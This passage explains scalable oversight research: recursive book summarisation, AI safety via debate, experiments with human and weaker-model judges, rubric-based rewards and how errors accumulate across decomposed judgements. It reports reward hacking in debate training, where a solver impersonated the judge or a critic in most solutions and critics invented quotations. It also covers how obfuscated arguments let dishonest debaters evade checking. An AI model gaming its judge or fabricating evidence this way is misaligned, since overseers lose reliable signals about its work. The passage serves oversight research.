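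If a model hypothetically shortened every 1,000 words to 100, a 100,000-word novel would need 100 section summaries, then ten summaries of those, then a final one. To compare two summaries of the same passage at any level, a person would read 1,200 words (the passage and both summaries) instead of the whole novel, which would take about five minutes.

| Level | Words to summarise | Summaries produced | Words per judgement |
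|---|---|---|---|
| Sections | 100,000 | 100 | 1,200 |
| Groups of ten sections | 10,000 | 10 | 1,200 |
| Whole book | 1,000 | 1 | 1,200 |

The people in the experiment could judge the model's work quickly without having read the entire books. This is direct evidence that people can supervise work on a text they haven't read in full. The model's summaries were sensible, but they matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of books.

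### Arguing before a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two agents to win debates judged by a person. The agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and the person decides which agent said the most useful true things. If one agent claims that a novel's captain dies in a storm, the other can quote a later chapter in which he is alive, so the judge needs to read only a page. The method depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the paper treats as a hypothesis to test by experiment.

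An agent can win by refuting a single point, so a debate needs to follow only one line of argument. The paper illustrates this with a count of prime numbers, and the same procedure works for counting how often a word appears in the novel. Alice gives a total and a figure for each half of the book, and the judge checks that the two figures add up to the total. If the total is false, at least one of the halves must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice then gives figures for the two quarters within that half, and so on. After 17 halvings of a 100,000-word book, they are arguing about one word, and the judge needs to read only that word.

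Irving and colleagues state the general result in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing they require. Suppose the judge is a program $J$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question $q$. Alice wins if

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\;J(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\dots)=1.$$

Alice has an opening statement $x_0$ that lets her answer any reply Bob makes, turn after turn, until the judge agrees with her. If Alice speaks only once, debate covers the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, it covers PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The result assumes perfect debaters and a judge who never makes a mistake on the final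 step.

The paper's only completed experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole digit and took turns showing pixels to a neural network that judged which of their claims was right. The network recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, and 88.9% when an honest program and a lying one chose the pixels. Part of the gain probably came from the honest program choosing informative pixels. Accuracy was lower, at 74.4%, when the liar didn't have to name its false digit in advance. The programs could show only pixels that contained ink, so the honest one could not disprove an 8 by pointing to a blank space where an 8 would have a stroke.

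### What happened when people were the judges?

The simplest help is a conversation with an AI system that might be wrong. In Bowman and colleagues' exam and timed reading tests, participants could chat with an unreliable language model. They did substantially better than the model alone and better than they had done without it, so they must have rejected some of its mistakes or contributed something it lacked.

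That advantage may not last as models improve. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies on topics where participants were unlikely to know anything relevant that the model didn't. The researchers hoped that more structured help would work better than ordinary conversation with a model, or that it would make the person and model together outperform a model that was already very accurate. None of their methods had an overall advantage.

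A model can also be trained to criticise. OpenAI researchers found in 2022 that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries, and another OpenAI group found the same for model-written code in 2024. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), which reviews this work, adds that the critics reported problems that weren't there. The 2022 study found that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise. It matters to developers whether models improve as critics faster than their answers become harder to criticise.

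In two experiments in 2022, judges answered questions about a long story after reading one or two rounds of debate between people, but the arguments did not significantly improve their accuracy. Michael and colleagues got better results in 2023 with human debaters who could consult a story hidden from the judge. Judges were more accurate with debate than with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the judges' errors under consultancy occurred because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, each debater can point out evidence the other left out.

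*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with 507 participants on little-known scientific and technical developments. Participants chose between a true statement and a false one, read an argument and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides of each debate, and each side had three turns of up to 100 words. About half the participants in each condition began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. The table also shows results for language models that judged the same kind of material without being told what to believe.

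| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | One adviser | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |

People improved by a statistically significant amount after a debate, but a typical judge was still wrong more than four times in ten, when guessing would be wrong five times in ten. The groups that read a debate and those that heard one adviser also started from different levels of accuracy. Their percentages are consistent with samples of 92 and 80 people, and in samples that small, a nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance.

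Irving and colleagues had worried that people would believe whatever they wanted to hear, and suggested a majority vote among several judges. Carro and colleagues combined answers they had already collected into such votes, and accuracy rose most when they gave more weight to more confident people. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. Without voting, answers given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, though they made up only about 28% of all answers. A developer could use those answers for training and have someone with more time judge the rest.

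Some questions need several experts because no single person knows enough. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses the fact that a specialist can often rule out an answer without knowing the right one. A heart specialist, for example, might be able to say only that a patient's illness is not a heart condition. The paper shows how to combine many of these partial answers to estimate a model's accuracy, and tests the method on medical and financial questions.

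### What happened when weaker models were the judges?

Most recent experiments replace the human judge with a language model weaker than the debaters, since it can deliver thousands of verdicts cheaply. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between strong models helped weaker judges who could not see the text under discussion. The advantage shrank when judges could read the text, which suggests that the debaters helped largely by finding the right passage. In another 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton at Google DeepMind, weak models judged questions in mathematics, coding and logic with no information hidden from them. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy on these questions, and did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Finding the right passage helps a judge who has no time to read a novel, but is less useful to one who can read every line of a proof without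 understanding it.

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge who can see everything. A model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. They compared this with a version in which only the solver argued. They scored the judge using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well it recognises right and wrong solutions. The last column shows how often judges who reached the correct verdict in a debate had checked the solution themselves.

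| Debaters | Judge | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | 7 to 14 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 16 | 100% |
| gpt-oss 120B | gpt-oss 20B | No significant gain | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | No significant gain | 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge tested what the critic said. The two judges that gained nothing mostly summarised the critic's opinion without testing it, and their critics were no better at spotting errors than the judges were. With only five pairs of models, this explanation is plausible but not established. In the pairs that gained, almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and rebuttals changed few verdicts. One independent critique may therefore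 be enough when the aim is only to label an answer.

During training, the debaters adapt to the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve mathematics problems, with the smaller Flash Lite as judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward $r$ was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that earned $1-r$. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

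Without a critic, the solver learned to deceive the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy reached a slightly higher peak and stayed near it.

| Training reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
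| Correct answers | 77.3% |

For a developer who can't tell when to stop training, the lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points. But the critic also learned tricks. In early trials its critiques kept getting longer, and it won almost every time because the judge favoured long text. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. When they weakened the judge further, the critic often invented quotations, and letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable. Rebuttals may therefore be more useful in training than they were in the labelling test by Elasky and colleagues.

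Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players. They also warn that good reasoning may be harder to distinguish from persuasive reasoning on questions with no objectively correct answer. The quality of a summary is partly such a question. As of October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no documented case of a leading AI company using this kind of scalable oversight protocol in production.

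### Feedback from written principles and checklists

A company can also have an AI system give the feedback. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write principles and a language model uses them to judge answers. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* describes the method as replacing human preferences with AI-generated feedback. People still choose the principles but no longer compare each pair of answers, so a developer can produce as many labels as its computing budget allows.

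A rubric is a list of criteria for one particular task, unlike principles such as "be honest", which apply to every answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each question in medicine and science, and label each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. Another model then judged whether an answer met the criteria, and its judgement served as the reward. A rubric for summaries of the novel might give 5 points for naming the murderer correctly, 3 for mentioning the second trial and 1 for keeping to one page. A summary that left out only the trial would score 6 out of 9.

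A rubric makes it easier to see why an answer scored well, and it has the judge decide several narrow questions instead of one broad one. But the judge still can't check facts it doesn't know unless the rubric supplies them, such as the murderer's name in a novel it hasn't read. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, the models wrote their criteria from existing reference answers. That is easy for a medical question with a known answer, but impossible for a question that nobody can answer yet.

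*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

$$\text{score}(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+B(y)+\epsilon,$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $B$ is the judge's combined bias, for example towards long or flattering answers, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. More votes from the same judge average out the noise but leave the bias, which training can then exploit.

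The criteria can also be poor. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) found that rubrics often miss important aspects, count the same aspect twice or reward the wrong thing, which makes the judge less accurate. Splitting broad criteria into finer ones and filtering out the bad ones raised the reward by up to 160% in training, compared with 10% to 20% for earlier rubrics. The model also improved on two separate tests, which suggests that it had not just learned to get higher scores from the judge.

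In a small experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), a model's average score on expert-written criteria rose from 0.774 to 0.825 over three passes through the data and then declined. The judge, a Gemini model, cost about $12 for the whole run, and at that price, checking whether the labels are any good can easily cost more than producing them. The researchers used a different model to check whether the answers had really improved or just suited the first judge, but the result was inconclusive.

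### Can errors hide between the pieces?

Splitting a judgement into pieces creates new opportunities for mistakes. Suppose a maid in chapter 2 of the novel mentions a missing glove, and in chapter 30 the glove identifies the murderer. A reader who sees only chapter 2 will reasonably prefer a summary of it that leaves the glove out. Even if everyone judges their own piece correctly, the final summary will still fail to explain how the detective solved the case.

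Ordinary mistakes can also add up. In the shuffling problem, a question about 32 shuffles depends, five levels down, on 32 single moves. If $X$ got each of these wrong 1% of the time and nothing corrected the errors, the final answer would be wrong more than a quarter of the time:

$$1-0.99^{32}\approx 0.28.$$

In the actual experiment, the program looked up single moves without error. Christiano and colleagues still found that the team was slightly less accurate on each level than $X$ was on the level below, because the team needed several correct answers at once.

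One reply to the worry that errors accumulate is that training can remove errors that follow no pattern, since a model that learns the general rule won't reproduce them. The decomposition program also returned a question mark, instead of passing on a guess, when the answers it received contradicted each other. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* doesn't settle whether errors accumulate, but suggests training agents to look for mistakes. If each level can keep its errors below some limit, the argument that the whole hierarchy is safe works like a proof by induction.

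These remedies are weaker against errors that the copies share. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven language models discuss a debate before giving their verdicts. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, members of the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. With a mixture of models and assigned personas, they gave up correct answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8% of the time. The researchers had instructed some of the models to hold false beliefs, so these percentages may not apply to mistakes that models make without such instructions. Still, the results suggest that a hierarchy should not consist entirely of copies of one model.

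Deliberate concealment is harder to deal with. In the word count example, Bob can always find the false half if he can count the words himself. But if Alice's claim involves a calculation too long for him to repeat, he may have good reason to think her total is wrong without knowing which half contains the error. If he guesses at each of the 17 steps, he finds the error about once in 131,000 debates. In the rest, he challenges something true and the judge sides with Alice. A December 2020 post on the AI Alignment Forum called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

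Theorists have responded by changing the rules of the debate. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which an honest debater can win with a polynomial number of computing steps even if the dishonest one uses exponentially many. They later proposed prover-estimator debate to protect honest debaters from obfuscated arguments. In these protocols the verifier is an algorithm that needs only a few human judgements. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that in ordinary use the verifier is a person, who may make mistakes when checking, so it includes the rate of those mistakes in its guarantees.

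Irving and colleagues also wanted judges to reward an agent that admits a question is too hard and successfully defends that position. Bob could then win by showing that nobody can check Alice's claim in the time available. But if this defence succeeds too easily, agents will use it for every difficult question and the debates will not settle any of them.

Proving that debate makes an AI system safe would require answers to all of these problems. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines a possible argument. Elasky and colleagues note that the argument requires a trustworthy reward from debate, as well as assumptions about obfuscated arguments and about whether training converges and explores enough behaviour.

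A developer can measure the error that remains in assisted judgments of the novel's summaries. A few people can read the whole book, judge a random sample of the summaries and compare their verdicts with the assisted ones. Because they have read the book, they would notice the missing glove. Irving and colleagues also imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen, where the debaters disagree about a single lemma. The judge may not understand most of the words in the lemma, and reading the other pages would not help.
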